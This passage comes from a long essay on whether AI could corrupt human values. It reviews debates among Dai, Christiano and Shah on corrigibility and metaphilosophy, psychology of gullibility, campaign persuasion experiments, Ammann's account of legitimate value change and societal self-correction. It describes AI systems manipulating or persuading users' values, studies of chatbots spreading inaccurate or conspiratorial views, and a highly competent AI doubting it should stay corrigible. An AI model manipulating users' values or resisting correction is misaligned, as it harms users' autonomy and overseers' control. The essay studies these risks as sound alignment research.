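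The model assumes that the user was right at the start. If the AI was right instead, then by the same arithmetic it gives up most of what it knew, and the user learns only a sixth of it. Christiano's standard is also less strict than a return to 0. He wants an AI to influence the user's values in the way the user wants, leaving the user no worse off than ordinary reflection would, which also leads to mistakes. Some movement is acceptable by that standard, but two points on a line don't show whether the movement is growth or damage.

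### Whether human values have a basin of their own

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai asked what might pull people back. He treated the overseer and the corrigible AI as a single agent whose values might differ from the overseer's true ones. The overseer might give too much weight to the ideology of his time. He might prefer advisers who agree with him, or admire moral certainty and have no interest in hearing arguments against his own beliefs. He might also not know which new experiences or changes to his own mind are safe. Dai argued that a corrigible AI is safe only if such an overseer ends up with the right values despite where he starts.

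If people do correct themselves in this way, Christiano's argument for corrigibility is weaker. He had contrasted corrigibility with a more ambitious plan, in which an AI learns human values and acts on them directly, and a small error in learning could be disastrous. A broad basin around human values would make small errors recoverable in that plan too. Dai concluded that he and others Christiano had persuaded should perhaps pay more attention to the alternatives.

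The alignment researcher Abram Demski guessed that the basin is thin in some dimensions and thick in others, and broad if people are careful enough. It is harder to be wrong about general principles of learning and thinking than about particular values, and people can see which principles are useful in practice. A system that works out values roughly as people do could check its reasoning against its best current idea of what a mistake is, and might remove mistakes faster than it makes new ones. Dai doubted that humanity would be this careful. By his count, which he called a generous overestimate, three people were working full-time on how philosophical method or people's preferences about their own preferences relate to AI. These topics had not gained attention as AI advanced, though some technical problems had.

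Another commenter thought that Dai had misdescribed the danger. They argued that when each AI builds the next, every AI in the chain refers back to the same human overseers, so errors don't build up as they would in a chain of copies. They thought it would be strange if a slight instability in those people led every successor to make the same mistake about what the people really want. The successors could cause problems by nudging people towards different preferences, but the commenter thought an AI would have to go to great lengths to do that. In the toy model, this means that the user hardly moves. The honest assistant gives a reason to doubt that claim, because it nudges its user merely by trying to help.

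A different comment questioned whether there is only one possible outcome. People shape the AI by correcting it, and the AI shapes the society in which the next generation grows up. Over several generations this could settle in many different states, and each step could look reasonable to the people of the time. The commenter's extreme case was a population that stimulates its own pleasure centres with implanted electrodes and sees nothing to correct. The proposed safeguard was to prefer, when two paths diverge, the one that leaves humans able to survive as hunter-gatherers. This is an odd test of moral progress, but it gives the process a fixed standard that doesn't depend on the AI or the people it has influenced.

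One reader could identify "true values" only as whatever people tend to reach by reflecting in the way they would most endorse. If such reflection doesn't converge, the phrase has no definite meaning. It is then less clear what missing the right answer would mean, but whoever influences the reflection has more power, since different influences would lead to different results. The same reader suggested studying convergence by surveying people before a retreat devoted to moral reflection and checking whether their starting views predict where they end up.

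Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change values or institutions any longer. One commenter argued that bad values are a catastrophe only if they become locked in, and that corrigibility is meant to prevent this. Dai thought a corrigible AI still carried a very high risk of lock-in, because its overseer might have bad preferences about how his own values should change. He added that if an AI had learned those preferences explicitly, researchers might be able to inspect them and notice that they were unsafe.

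### What counts as irreversible

Shah's other safeguard was for AI to avoid irreversible, high-impact actions while people work out what they want. Dai objected that almost every action has some consequences that nobody can undo. People call an action reversible when they can undo its effect on the things they care about, so an AI needs some idea of what those things are to judge whether an action is reversible.

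If the uncertainty about values is small, the AI can avoid anything that some plausible set of values would count as irreversible, but if it is large, this rule forbids nearly everything. Dai gives the example of a negative utilitarian, someone who cares above all about reducing suffering. Such a person might believe that he should spend all his resources on stopping the technological progress that leads to space colonisation. He would then count any other use of them as an irreversible loss.

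Shah replied that he meant something less exact. He thought an AI should roughly continue the status quo and ask for approval before doing anything a human would find crazy, just as most employees know which decisions to take to a manager. This rule is workable for familiar decisions, but it relies on the judgement of the person giving approval, and Dai worried that being asked about a strange or tempting option could itself corrupt that person. He thought a powerful AI would have to break such a question into smaller ones that the person could safely handle, then work out from the answers what the person would have said about the whole question.

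Shah later suggested that the AI could hold back risky questions until it had helped its overseers develop a theory of value corruption. Dai feared that in a fast-moving world a cautious AI would be unable to decide or would be forced into a series of poor but safe-looking choices, while a less cautious one might corrupt its user despite trying hard not to.

### Engineering ahead of philosophy

The plan to wait also assumes that AI will become good at philosophy soon enough. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai wrote that a good long-term future seems to depend on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly. He listed five ways this might happen. People could solve the problems in advance and program the answers into AI. They could solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct, and program that into AI instead.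 AI could learn philosophical reasoning from humans. Humanity could stop technological progress after AI but before colonising space, and spend thousands or millions of years reflecting. Or AI could be corrigible to its users, and enough of them could care about philosophy to get it right eventually, with no disaster in the meantime.

Shah had planned to write in his newsletter that he was most optimistic about the last of these, and that it would "just work". He took this out after arguing with Dai, saying he had no good arguments for his optimism, though he was still optimistic.

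He did have a good argument against working on metaphilosophy early. If it is too hard even for AI, he saw no reason for people to start on it. If people can solve it, they should find it easier with a corrigible AI to help. Dai answered that an AI that is poor at philosophy will also be poor at metaphilosophy, which is itself philosophy, and that it may speed up technology a great deal in the meantime. Shah agreed that technology would move faster than philosophy, as it already does, but said the relevant question was whether AI would make the gap grow faster than it otherwise would.

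Dai thought it would, because developers can check ideas in science and engineering with experiments or simulations, which lets them train AI hard on these subjects without it going badly wrong. They have no equivalent way to check ideas in philosophy. Companies also have more to gain from technical ability than from philosophical ability. Dai has since compared AI companies to a firm that tries to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists, because the only professional philosopher he knew of at any of them was Amanda Askell at Anthropic.

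Shah replied that AI might have much the same mix of abilities as people, because developers were training it in a way that resembled how human abilities developed. He added that philosophy might even gain more from AI than technology does, since a lot of philosophical writing is freely available and humans are only just capable of philosophy, so there may be more room for improvement. Dai pointed out that there was probably at least ten times as much scientific and technical writing. Shah accepted that the lack of experimental checks was a strong argument if AI works on these subjects directly. If AI has to work through human reasoning, he thought it was a reason for pessimism about philosophy, but not for thinking that AI would widen the gap.

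They were arguing from systems such as GPT-2, an early language model, and had no measurements of philosophical skill. In the interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, the research organisation Forethought raised the same question with Dai, asking whether the wisdom of the most advanced AI must lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. Progress in those three subjects can't settle the question, because developers can check answers there but not in philosophy. A high score on a test of philosophical competence may only show that a model argues in ways the graders find convincing. Dai had made a similar point to Shah, asking how anyone would know, without having solved metaphilosophy, whether an AI was helping with philosophy or leading people astray.

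Training an AI to defer may also make it a worse philosopher. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai considered how a very competent AI might view being corrigible to a species that is not very good at philosophy or strategy. Such an AI would have reasons to doubt that it should be corrigible, and training for corrigibility may suppress those doubts. A commenter found the argument interesting but thought it might depend on thinking of AI systems as natural agents. An assistant with no philosophical views of its own would have no such doubts to suppress, but it would still have to judge which arguments are good enough to show its user.

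### Metaphilosophy and the case for a pause

Dai cares about metaphilosophy partly because it bears on why manipulation should be easier than defence. An AI can easily learn to manipulate people, since its owner can check whether the target has adopted the desired value or behaviour. A defending AI has to let good arguments through and stop those that are merely persuasive, and nobody has a reliable test for telling them apart.

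Dai therefore thinks that defence against AI persuasion may require a solution to metaphilosophy. He expects this to take at least several decades, judging by comparable fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. He favours a long pause in AI development, together with work on increasing human intelligence. He would use the pause to try to solve metaphilosophy or find other ways to make AI better at philosophy. He also argues that many chances to improve the future come early in the transition to advanced AI, and that people will lose them for good if they aren't ready.

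One of Dai's critics replied that no achievable pause would be long enough to solve the problems, and another that a decade might make little difference to problems people have worked on for centuries. A third thought that Dai had set the goal too high and might end up using an unsolvable problem to justify a policy with major downsides. We may only need to understand a question well enough to take a particular step safely by a particular date. This is a fair objection to demanding a complete theory of philosophy, but even a partial defence against bad arguments would take time to develop.

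### What would make waiting safe

Waiting is safe only if intent alignment succeeds and the people in charge of AI want help with their values. Shah was very pessimistic about what would happen if they didn't want it, and saw this as a problem of persuading and coordinating people. Christiano suspected that most people don't care about preventing drift in their values or think much about how their preferences change. Dai couldn't reconcile this with Christiano's numbers, which seemed to imply a loss of only about 2 per cent. He wondered whether Christiano thought most of the damage was unavoidable, or that people who don't care how their values change lose nothing when they do.

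People who do care must also be able to act cautiously without falling behind their competitors. Christiano thought aligned AI would help, because it could compete on a person's behalf while that person's values developed separately. In the extreme case, the person could reflect in isolation at their own pace, or even wait in cold storage, and take control of their resources once ready. Dai worried that careful AI systems would lose ground to less careful ones, and that even a small number of corrupted people with powerful AI could do enormous harm.

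Shah hoped that society would agree on limits in advance, since people find it easier to give up things they don't have yet. For example, someone who is about to get a hovercar would find it easier to put off a trip to Mars. Dai asked whether the same reasoning would once have led people to predict that humanity would agree not to develop AI.

Finally, help has to arrive before people's values have changed too much, and Christiano himself described how it might come too late. He thought there was perhaps an even chance that AI would speed up the causes of drift far more than it speeds up understanding of how to prevent it. People might then go through several generations' worth of change before AI had done enough work on the problem to replace what is known today, and a single generation's drift could perhaps halve the value of the future. He gave the problem less weight partly because this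 scenario depends on several uncertain steps. But if they all hold, the later people who inherit the problem will already have the altered values. Of Christiano's two tasks, working out how to deliberate can wait for aligned AI, but protecting people from errors has to start before they rely on that AI for moral advice.

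## The reply that human judgement is sounder than the problem assumes

People need less protection from moral error if their own judgement is sound. Dai's comparison of people to machine-learning systems implies that they judge badly in most unfamiliar situations. Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it seems. Psychologists who study gullibility have argued, independently of this debate, that people are hard to mislead, and one of Dai's readers doubted that a person's values can be wrong at all.

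### Explicit reasoning

Shah agreed with Dai about intuition, expecting people's quick value judgements to be "horribly wrong" anywhere outside present-day environments. But people can also reason explicitly, and they have some sense of what they do and don't know. Shah thought this should let them notice when they are facing something like an adversarial example.

Shah pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved. The program's mislabelling of the photograph is a different sort of failure, because the photograph is almost identical to pictures it labels correctly. Getting confused about the moral status of creatures in a computer game is a much less serious weakness than failing on cases so similar to ones already handled correctly. Shah still agreed, on balance, that some wrong arguments are probably extremely persuasive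 even to careful reasoners, but he thought the case was less obvious than Dai had suggested.

Much of the success Shah had in mind comes from subjects in which people can test their ideas against results. An engineer with a convincing but wrong theory of bridges finds out when a bridge collapses. Nobody has a comparable test for a theory of what people ought to value, which is also why Dai expects AI to be slow to improve at philosophy. Past success is therefore better evidence about human reasoning in general than about moral reasoning.

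Christiano asked what the comparison added to the claim that people behave badly on some inputs, which hardly anyone disputes. He thought the details of the human problem and its possible solutions were quite different from those in machine-learning security. Dai answered that the comparison had convinced him that people behave sensibly on only a small range of inputs. They disagree about the size of that range, which an analogy can't measure.

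### Intuition and reasoning as checks on each other

Dai accepted that people have a safety mechanism, in which intuition and explicit reasoning check each other and a person feels confused when they conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons his way to what he already wanted to believe. A person can also be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Even when the mechanism works, it only produces confusion, and Dai wasn't sure what a person who is confused about his values can safely do next.

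He thought the mechanism was often good enough to stop people from exploiting each other's weaknesses, with Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as possible exceptions. He doubted it would withstand a much more powerful search for those weaknesses. Someone with enough time and friendly people to talk to might eventually reach the right answers through explicit reasoning, but perhaps only if they were among the few who are especially good at it.

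Dai asked whether anyone had protected image-labelling programs in the same way, by having different kinds of system check each other. Shah knew of some related results. An image that fools one deep-learning program tends to fool others with a different design, so using several together mostly doesn't help. Some simpler methods, which work roughly by comparing a new image with the most similar stored ones, seemed harder to fool, but he didn't know whether anyone had combined them with deep learning. A second check is useful only if it fails on different inputs from the first. Intuition and reasoning are different processes, but a person's wishes and upbringing shape both, so some of their errors will coincide.

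Dai had listed moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. Another commenter thought that reflection was the unsafe part, because it can lead to any conclusion, and that basic instincts keep it under control. In his example, someone has a grand theory of society that requires killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but feels instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

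Nazism fits both accounts. Its racial theory of history could override ordinary revulsion at killing, but it also drew on hostility to outsiders, which people can feel without a theory.

Dai replied to the commenter with his example of the game whose creatures seem sentient. A participant tried to settle it with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, perspectives or ideas, except possibly by their owner. Under this principle, the player may shut the game down if he saves it first and might resume it one day, and he may delete identical copies if he needs the resources for something unique.

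Dai tested the principle on two creatures in separate, isolated computers. One can press a button that destroys the other's computer and earns it a small reward. The first creature has never had access to the other's knowledge, so it loses nothing unique by pressing the button, and the principle seems to let it do so. In a second version, the first creature can read everything the other knows, and the other is suffering terribly with no end in sight. Under the principle, the first creature now shouldn't press the button, and the suffering makes no difference. Dai thought both answers were wrong. The participant replied that he had claimed only that the principle makes sense in many real situations.

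The exchange is a small example of the safety mechanism working. Dai rejected an explicit principle because its implications conflicted with his intuition that suffering matters. But his intuition was about virtual creatures, and he had said that nobody should trust their instincts in such cases. He later suggested using intuition and reasoning as safety checks on each other. That seems better than trusting either alone, though it doesn't settle which to follow when they conflict.

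### Epistemic vigilance

People learn most of what they know from others, who may be mistaken or lying. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) claimed that humans have mental mechanisms that keep communication worthwhile despite this risk. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the paper, later argued that people are not gullible at all.

Mercier's argument starts from evolution. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them, and listeners would do better to ignore speech. Communication therefore lasts only if listeners benefit from it on the whole, which requires some way of rejecting harmful messages. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews experiments in psychology and concludes that people have such defences and that these defences work well. People check whether a message is plausible given what they already believe, and they trust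 a source more if it seems competent and well-meaning.

Mercier extended the argument to mass persuasion in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Medieval peasants drove priests to despair by resisting Christian teaching, and he says that Nazi propaganda could not even make Germans like the Nazis. When people accept false ideas, it is often because the ideas are intuitive. The earth looks flat, so someone with no other information will readily believe that it is. People often profess stranger beliefs to impress or annoy others, without really holding them. Mercier thinks the more common mistake is to reject something true, such as the effectiveness of vaccines.

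His account directly answers one of Dai's examples. As Harkness (2020) summarises it, demagogues have mostly succeeded by drawing on ideas that people already held or by repression, and their propaganda has served more to signal power than to persuade. If so, Nazism is poor evidence that a clever speaker can give people new values. It may still be evidence for the other half of Dai's worry, because people who had lived with certain prejudices for years did terrible things when their circumstances changed, which looks like distributional shift.

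Mercier also concedes a point much like Dai's. He says modern life strains these defences, because people now have to judge claims about strangers and distant events, often without knowing where the information came from. He would be surprised if defences that evolved in small communities worked perfectly on such claims.

### Deception despite vigilance

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people are less gullible than most scholars have thought, but not that deception is therefore rare or usually unsuccessful. Mercier says that people reject messages that don't fit their existing views and plans. The review points out that this leaves them open to messages that do fit, and a deceiver can choose those.

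Mercier himself provides some of the best evidence for this. He once gave twenty euros to a man who said he was a doctor and had lost his wallet. He compares this with the methods of Samuel Thompson, who worked in New York and Philadelphia around 1850 and was the first person to be called a con man. Thompson would greet a stranger as an old acquaintance, complain that people no longer trusted each other, and bet that the stranger wouldn't trust him with his watch. Some people handed it over because refusing would have been rude. Mercier and Thompson's victims could be conned through their good manners, without being credulous. The Traditions of Conflict reviewer thought this made manipulation look common, since every society has conventions that people are reluctant to challenge.

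The reviewer also argued that vigilance encourages more elaborate deception. One example is the anthropologist Manvir Singh's theory of shamanism, in which shamans compete to convince a sceptical audience that they can influence illness, weather and other things nobody controls. This competition makes their performances increasingly elaborate. If this is right, human defences are adapted to deception by other humans, and their success so far has depended partly on how much effort and skill the deceivers could put in.

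### Field experiments on political persuasion

Election campaigns offer a better test than historical anecdotes, because the persuaders are professionals and researchers can choose at random who hears from them. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined the results of 40 field experiments in the United States and added nine studies of their own. Campaigns contacted voters by post, by telephone, on the doorstep or through advertising. The table gives the average effect, in percentage points, on support for a candidate or proposal in the 40 earlier experiments.

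| Type of election and timing | Average effect | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

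The first row means that a campaign changes the mind of about one voter in 800, or about one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Kalla and Broockman regard this as zero in practice. They think the early effects and the effects in primaries are real, although both intervals include zero. Leaving out one study raises the early effect to 3.16 points, with an interval from 1.34 to 4.99.

Their own studies tested doorstep conversations, which they expected to be the most persuasive kind of contact. Working America, a canvassing organisation, recruited voters by post for online surveys that covered many subjects, so that people wouldn't connect the questions with a later visit. In the randomised experiments, canvassers then visited these voters. They asked some voters which issue mattered most and argued for a candidate on that issue, and had an unrelated conversation with the rest. Everyone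 who answered the door received an invitation to a follow-up survey.

The canvassers were good at their job. They raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in a Democratic primary in Philadelphia. In August 2016 they raised support for Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate by roughly 6 points, but the effect had disappeared by election day. The pooled effect on support close to the 2016 general election was almost exactly zero.

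Kalla and Broockman think this is because, by the end of a campaign, voters know each candidate's party and have heard both sides' arguments. Voters could still be persuaded in primaries and ballot measures, which lack party labels. In North Carolina, canvassers talked about other races and then handed out leaflets that seemed to shift support in a non-partisan judicial election by about 9 points. The effect on the race for governor was smaller and uncertain.

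These results support Mercier's claim that mass persuasion often fails. But some of the resistance seems to come from party labels and competing messages rather than good judgement. A new moral question, such as whether someone may shut down a game full of apparently sentient creatures, is more like a ballot measure than a presidential election because it comes with no party label and few familiar arguments.

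### How far the evidence carries over to stronger persuaders

The experiments mostly measured a single brief contact from a persuader who learned little about the voter, but they also show what some systematic searching can add. Early in the campaign, Working America ran experiments in several states to find which groups of voters were changing their minds, and then concentrated on those groups. In a short brief on the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. The evidence for the late effects didn't come from randomised trials, and they warned that it might be a fluke. But this is the method Dai worries about, in which a persuader tries things, measures who has changed, and does more of what works. An AI could do this separately for each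 person, and during the conversation instead of between stages of a campaign.

The defences Mercier describes also depend on what people can tell about a speaker. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) hypothesises that the training which makes chatbots useful may also give them characteristics that get past those defences, even when nobody intends to deceive. This has not been established, but some experiments are consistent with it. Chatbots' most persuasive arguments tend to be their least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), whereas good plausibility checks should make inaccurate arguments less persuasive. Chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories, although a corrective conversation reversed the effect in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). People do remain somewhat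 vigilant. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people give weight to a chatbot's moral advice without simply accepting it.

Two of the findings about human persuaders probably do apply to AI. The effect of a single message usually fades, and it is weaker when people also hear the other side. Both findings give reason to doubt that one conversation with a clever machine could permanently change someone's values. They are less reassuring about an assistant that someone consults every day. Mercier says that changing people's minds against their inclinations takes long-standing trust, proven expertise and sound arguments. A good AI assistant would acquire the first two by being useful, and Dai's honest assistant would then need only an argument that seems sound to change the user's mind.

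Vigilance protects people from what others tell them, so it doesn't help with some of Dai's other examples. An AI that searches ten million options for the one a person will like most, or gives him more power than he can handle, may not be telling him anything false or even trying to persuade him.

### Whether values can be wrong

The reader who asked Dai how values could be wrong if they are the standard went on to argue that calling a basic value arbitrary is no criticism of it. People don't hold basic values for the sake of anything else, so all such values are arbitrary in a sense. He also doubted that people give random answers about alien situations. He expected to be indifferent between two outcomes he didn't understand, and if an argument then led him to prefer one, it would probably have changed his beliefs rather than his values. Similarly, someone unsure whether to spend public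 money on schools or hospitals may not know what each would achieve.

Dai partly agreed. He said that people's values probably apply to their mental models of the world rather than directly to the world, so in a sufficiently alien situation they may be unable to form any judgement. But people are still vulnerable, because the parts of the mind that build these models can also be fooled. A person with perfectly good values will still act badly if he has a false picture of what he is doing. As for which values are wrong, Dai thought people could use philosophical reasoning to work out how to extend the less arbitrary parts of what they value to new cases. This will not convince anyone who believes that questions about values have no right answers.

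Another reader offered Dai a dilemma. If people can never identify the situations in which their values go wrong, the problem has no solution. If they can, as when someone recognises that he is addicted to social media, then their complete values were never wrong, and an AI that understood those values would avoid the same mistakes. But a person may recognise an addiction only after several years, or only after someone else has taken the phone away, and an AI that learned from his behaviour may have strengthened the addiction in the meantime.

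Defining value corruption by informed and unpressured reflection is one way to meet the objection, since it measures people against their own considered judgement. Nora Ammann looks instead at how a change in values came about. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She uses "legitimate" roughly as political philosophers do when they discuss institutions, to describe a procedure rather than its outcome.

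Ammann's examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he comes to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley never sets out to like jazz, but a recommender system keeps showing them videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed. Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, and says Finley's has elements of both. She gives most weight to how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it.

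Ammann presents this as a starting point, and readers found hard cases for it. One compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might be glad to have made such a change even though he couldn't turn back. Another raised antidepressants, which can alter what people value. Taking them voluntarily seems to make the change legitimate, but a patient may consent without knowing what the treatment will do to him. Ammann accepts that her standard would rule out some good changes, but she thinks giving it up risks much worse. For example, the standard would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that made the change legitimate for everyone involved.

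### A religious conversion and an engineered addiction

Suppose a woman with no religion starts going to church with a friend, reads, argues with the priest for a year, and joins. On Ammann's account, her case is much like Daniel's. If she had reached the same faith in a group that cut her off from her family and kept her short of sleep, her case would be like Elsa's. Ammann's standard separates the two cases without requiring a judgement on whether the faith is true.

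The reflection standard has more trouble, because it depends on whether the woman would reject the change if she were well informed. If she were, she would presumably approve of her conversion if God exists, and might well reject it if not. Nobody can fully apply the standard without first settling whether God exists. It can still show whether she would keep her faith after learning how the church had persuaded her, which is often sufficient to expose a fraud.

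A man might download a game whose designers tested thousands of versions to find the one players find hardest to stop playing, and six months later be playing it five hours a day. If he wishes he could stop, the change clearly fails the reflection standard. It isn't clear that his values have changed, since he may care about his family as much as before but act against that concern. Even someone who thinks values can never be wrong can object to what the designers did.

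The case is harder if he has come to believe that the game is the best thing in his life. The reflection standard then depends on what he would think without the craving, perhaps after a month away from the game. People could reasonably disagree about whether the month had restored his judgement or just turned him into someone else. Ammann's account gives a clearer answer because the designers set out to weaken his ability to stop, and it doesn't matter much that he chose to download the game.

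Dai's honest assistant gives the opposite result. Its user agreed to hear the arguments, asked whatever he liked and could have ended the conversation at any time, so the change in his values looks legitimate by Ammann's standard. It can count as corruption only by the reflection standard, and only if the arguments contain a flaw he would recognise after thinking for longer. He may never recognise that flaw if he does his thinking with the same assistant.

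## The reply that societies correct their own values

A flaw that one person never notices may be obvious to others. Dai could therefore be right about individuals but too pessimistic about societies, if societies are good at noticing and reversing their errors of fact or value. On this view, individuals' judgement doesn't have to be reliable as long as others are free to criticise it.

### How correction works

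The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic account in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought political philosophers were wrong to ask who should rule. Any ruler may turn out to be bad or incompetent, so Popper asked how to organise institutions so that such rulers can't do too much damage. His test of a democracy was whether people can remove their government without bloodshed. He also preferred reform in small steps, because people can see what a small change has done and undo it. A plan to rebuild a whole society changes so much at once that nobody can tell which part failed.

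Jonathan Rauch, an American journalist, applied similar ideas to knowledge in *The Constitution of Knowledge* (2021). He describes scientists, reporters, judges and others as members of a network that follows two rules. The first is that nobody gets the final say, so every claim stays open to challenge. The second is that nobody has special personal authority, so a claim counts as knowledge only if other people can check it, whoever they are. Members of the network are as biased as anyone else, but scientists have rivals who are eager to find the flaws they miss in their own theories.

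Together, these accounts describe correction as a sequence of steps. A law does harm, and someone who is free to publish the evidence does so. An opposition party takes up the complaint to help it win the next election. Voters remove the ministers responsible, or the ministers change course first. Parliament then repeals the law. Nobody has to be especially wise or unselfish, but every step has to work. Criticism achieves little if nobody with influence gains by repeating it, and a new government can't reverse a change that is already locked in.

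### Errors of value

A rival party can often show that a law failed to do what its supporters wanted. It is harder to show that they wanted the wrong thing, and if nearly everyone wants it, no rival gains by objecting. Citizens of ancient Athens debated policy in public and replaced most of their officials every year, yet they kept slaves throughout.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explains how societies overcome such errors, using Britain's abolition of slavery as her main case. She argues that power biases people's moral beliefs, because those who benefit from an arrangement rarely have to listen to those who suffer from it. Moral argument alone seldom corrects this bias. People also have to petition, protest, boycott or resist until the powerful take their claims seriously. She thinks societies also learn by trying new arrangements. British politicians treated emancipation as an experiment,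 because slaveholders had predicted that freed people wouldn't work.

Whether that experiment succeeded depended on who was judging it. Sugar production in Jamaica fell after emancipation, partly because many freed people preferred to farm their own land. Planters called this a failure, but farming their own land was much of what these freed people wanted from emancipation. So an experiment can correct a mistaken value only when people listen to the right judges.

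Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that human moral psychology is flexible, and that whether people extend moral concern to outsiders depends on signs of danger. People who feel safe from disease, scarcity and hostile groups can be generous to strangers, while people who feel threatened become more exclusive. Moral progress is therefore possible but easy to reverse, for example by a demagogue who persuades people that they are in danger when they are not. This position is more cautious than the claim that open societies improve on their own, and it identifies people's sense of danger as something AI could manipulate.

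### The same argument applied to AI

Shah's optimism about AI depends on a version of this process. He expected that "we will see problems in advance" and solve them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He also expected machine-learning researchers to find real solutions instead of patches that stop working as systems become more capable. He was optimistic about the philosophical problems too, but thought a risk only to future people was more likely to come about, other things being equal, because people would care less about it. He had recently become less optimistic about competition between developers after talking to AI governance researchers.

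Shah's reason applies less well to value corruption than to machines with the wrong goals. Hardly anyone wants a machine that disobeys its owner, but some owners would like one that changes other people's values. People whose values have already changed may also not see a problem that needs fixing.

Richard Ngo, who used to work on alignment and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in an exchange with Dai that traditional liberal rules of thumb are a better guide than careful philosophy. Dai had said that people are still so far from understanding what they ought to value that the most important thing is to keep their options open. Ngo replied that, leaving aside risks to human survival, keeping options open requires roughly what classical liberals already want. They oppose expansionist powers, which prevents global lock-in. They uphold democracy to prevent political lock-in at home,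 and free speech to prevent ideological lock-in. They also favor economic and technological growth, which gives later generations more options. Ngo took the agreement as a sign that these rules are robust, since people can reach them from many starting points.

He also thought philosophy could be dangerous, because the people who commit too early to one detailed system of values have often been intellectuals. In his view, elites have believed in communism, libertarianism and religion more fervently than ordinary people, so a society might be safer with less philosophy. Ngo thought political activism, including the work of free-speech campaigners and whistleblowers, matters about as much to moral progress as philosophical reasoning, because it maintains the societies in which progress can happen.

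Dai thought the overlap with liberalism might be a coincidence. One of his priorities, getting more people to base their values on careful reasoning, is not a standard liberal aim. He asked why the rules should be trusted without a deeper principle to show when they need adjusting. Ngo conceded that many broad rules of thumb fail when human survival is at stake, though fewer than people think. That exception is important because Dai is worried about conditions that no liberal society has faced.

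Ngo also asked for historical cases in which careful philosophy, or the lack of it, had made the biggest difference. Dai's examples of harm from careless thinking included social Darwinism and Sun Yat-sen's attempt to turn China from a monarchy into a republic almost overnight. His positive examples included the idea that what is natural is not automatically good, and the fact that many AI researchers now know how complicated and uncertain human values are. He did not list abolition, but he did include an argument, which he had directed an AI model to write, that the Enlightenment idea of natural rights was philosophically vague. Many opponents of slavery relied on that idea. If the argument is right, this favours Ngo, because one of the clearest cases of moral progress owed a good deal to philosophy that Dai considers careless.

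### Regulation and resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a more practical version of this reply. They expect society to manage AI much as it has managed earlier technologies. American steamboat, mining, meatpacking and garment companies sacrificed safety to compete, because workers and customers suffered most of the harm from accidents. Regulators stopped this by making companies pay for the harm they caused, or by imposing inspections and standards.

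Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively and fell behind, largely because it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference. They favour resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, together with keeping power decentralised. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up their view of catastrophic risk as work still to do, but on track. He expected AI to transform society over decades, which would give this kind of correction time to work.

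Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample to their own argument. Companies arguably neglected safety when they designed the algorithms that choose what people see, competition from TikTok pushed them further in that direction, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happened mainly because the harm is hard to attribute. After a car crash, investigators can usually find out whether the car was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about whether an algorithm is responsible when millions of people become angrier or lonelier. People have also had more than a century to develop standards for transport, and in the early decades of the car, hardly anyone thought that safety was the manufacturer's job.

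Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Value corruption belongs with social media, because it leaves no visible accident like a car crash and the person affected may sincerely say that he is better off. They propose gathering evidence early and requiring companies to be open about their systems. That could help, but someone would first have to decide what counts as evidence that a value has been corrupted.

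### Morality as a competition for status

Dai has a more basic doubt about moral self-correction. In 2021 he wrote that many alignment researchers picture people as confused about morality and willing to reason their way to something better. He thought this was true of few people besides moral philosophers and the researchers themselves. For everyone else he preferred the account in Will Storr's *The Status Game*, in which people display virtue to win their group's approval, and each group largely makes up what counts as virtue.

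Storr acknowledges that this competition does a lot of good. It is why billionaires pay for libraries, and perhaps why only 31 of 11,672 organ donations in one American study were anonymous. But it rewards people for meeting their group's current standards, whatever those are. Marie Stopes, whom readers of *The Guardian* voted Woman of the Millennium for her work on birth control, was also an anti-Semite and a eugenicist. The writer Arthur Koestler wrote that when he joined the Communist Party in 1931, the whole universe fell into place and his doubts ended.

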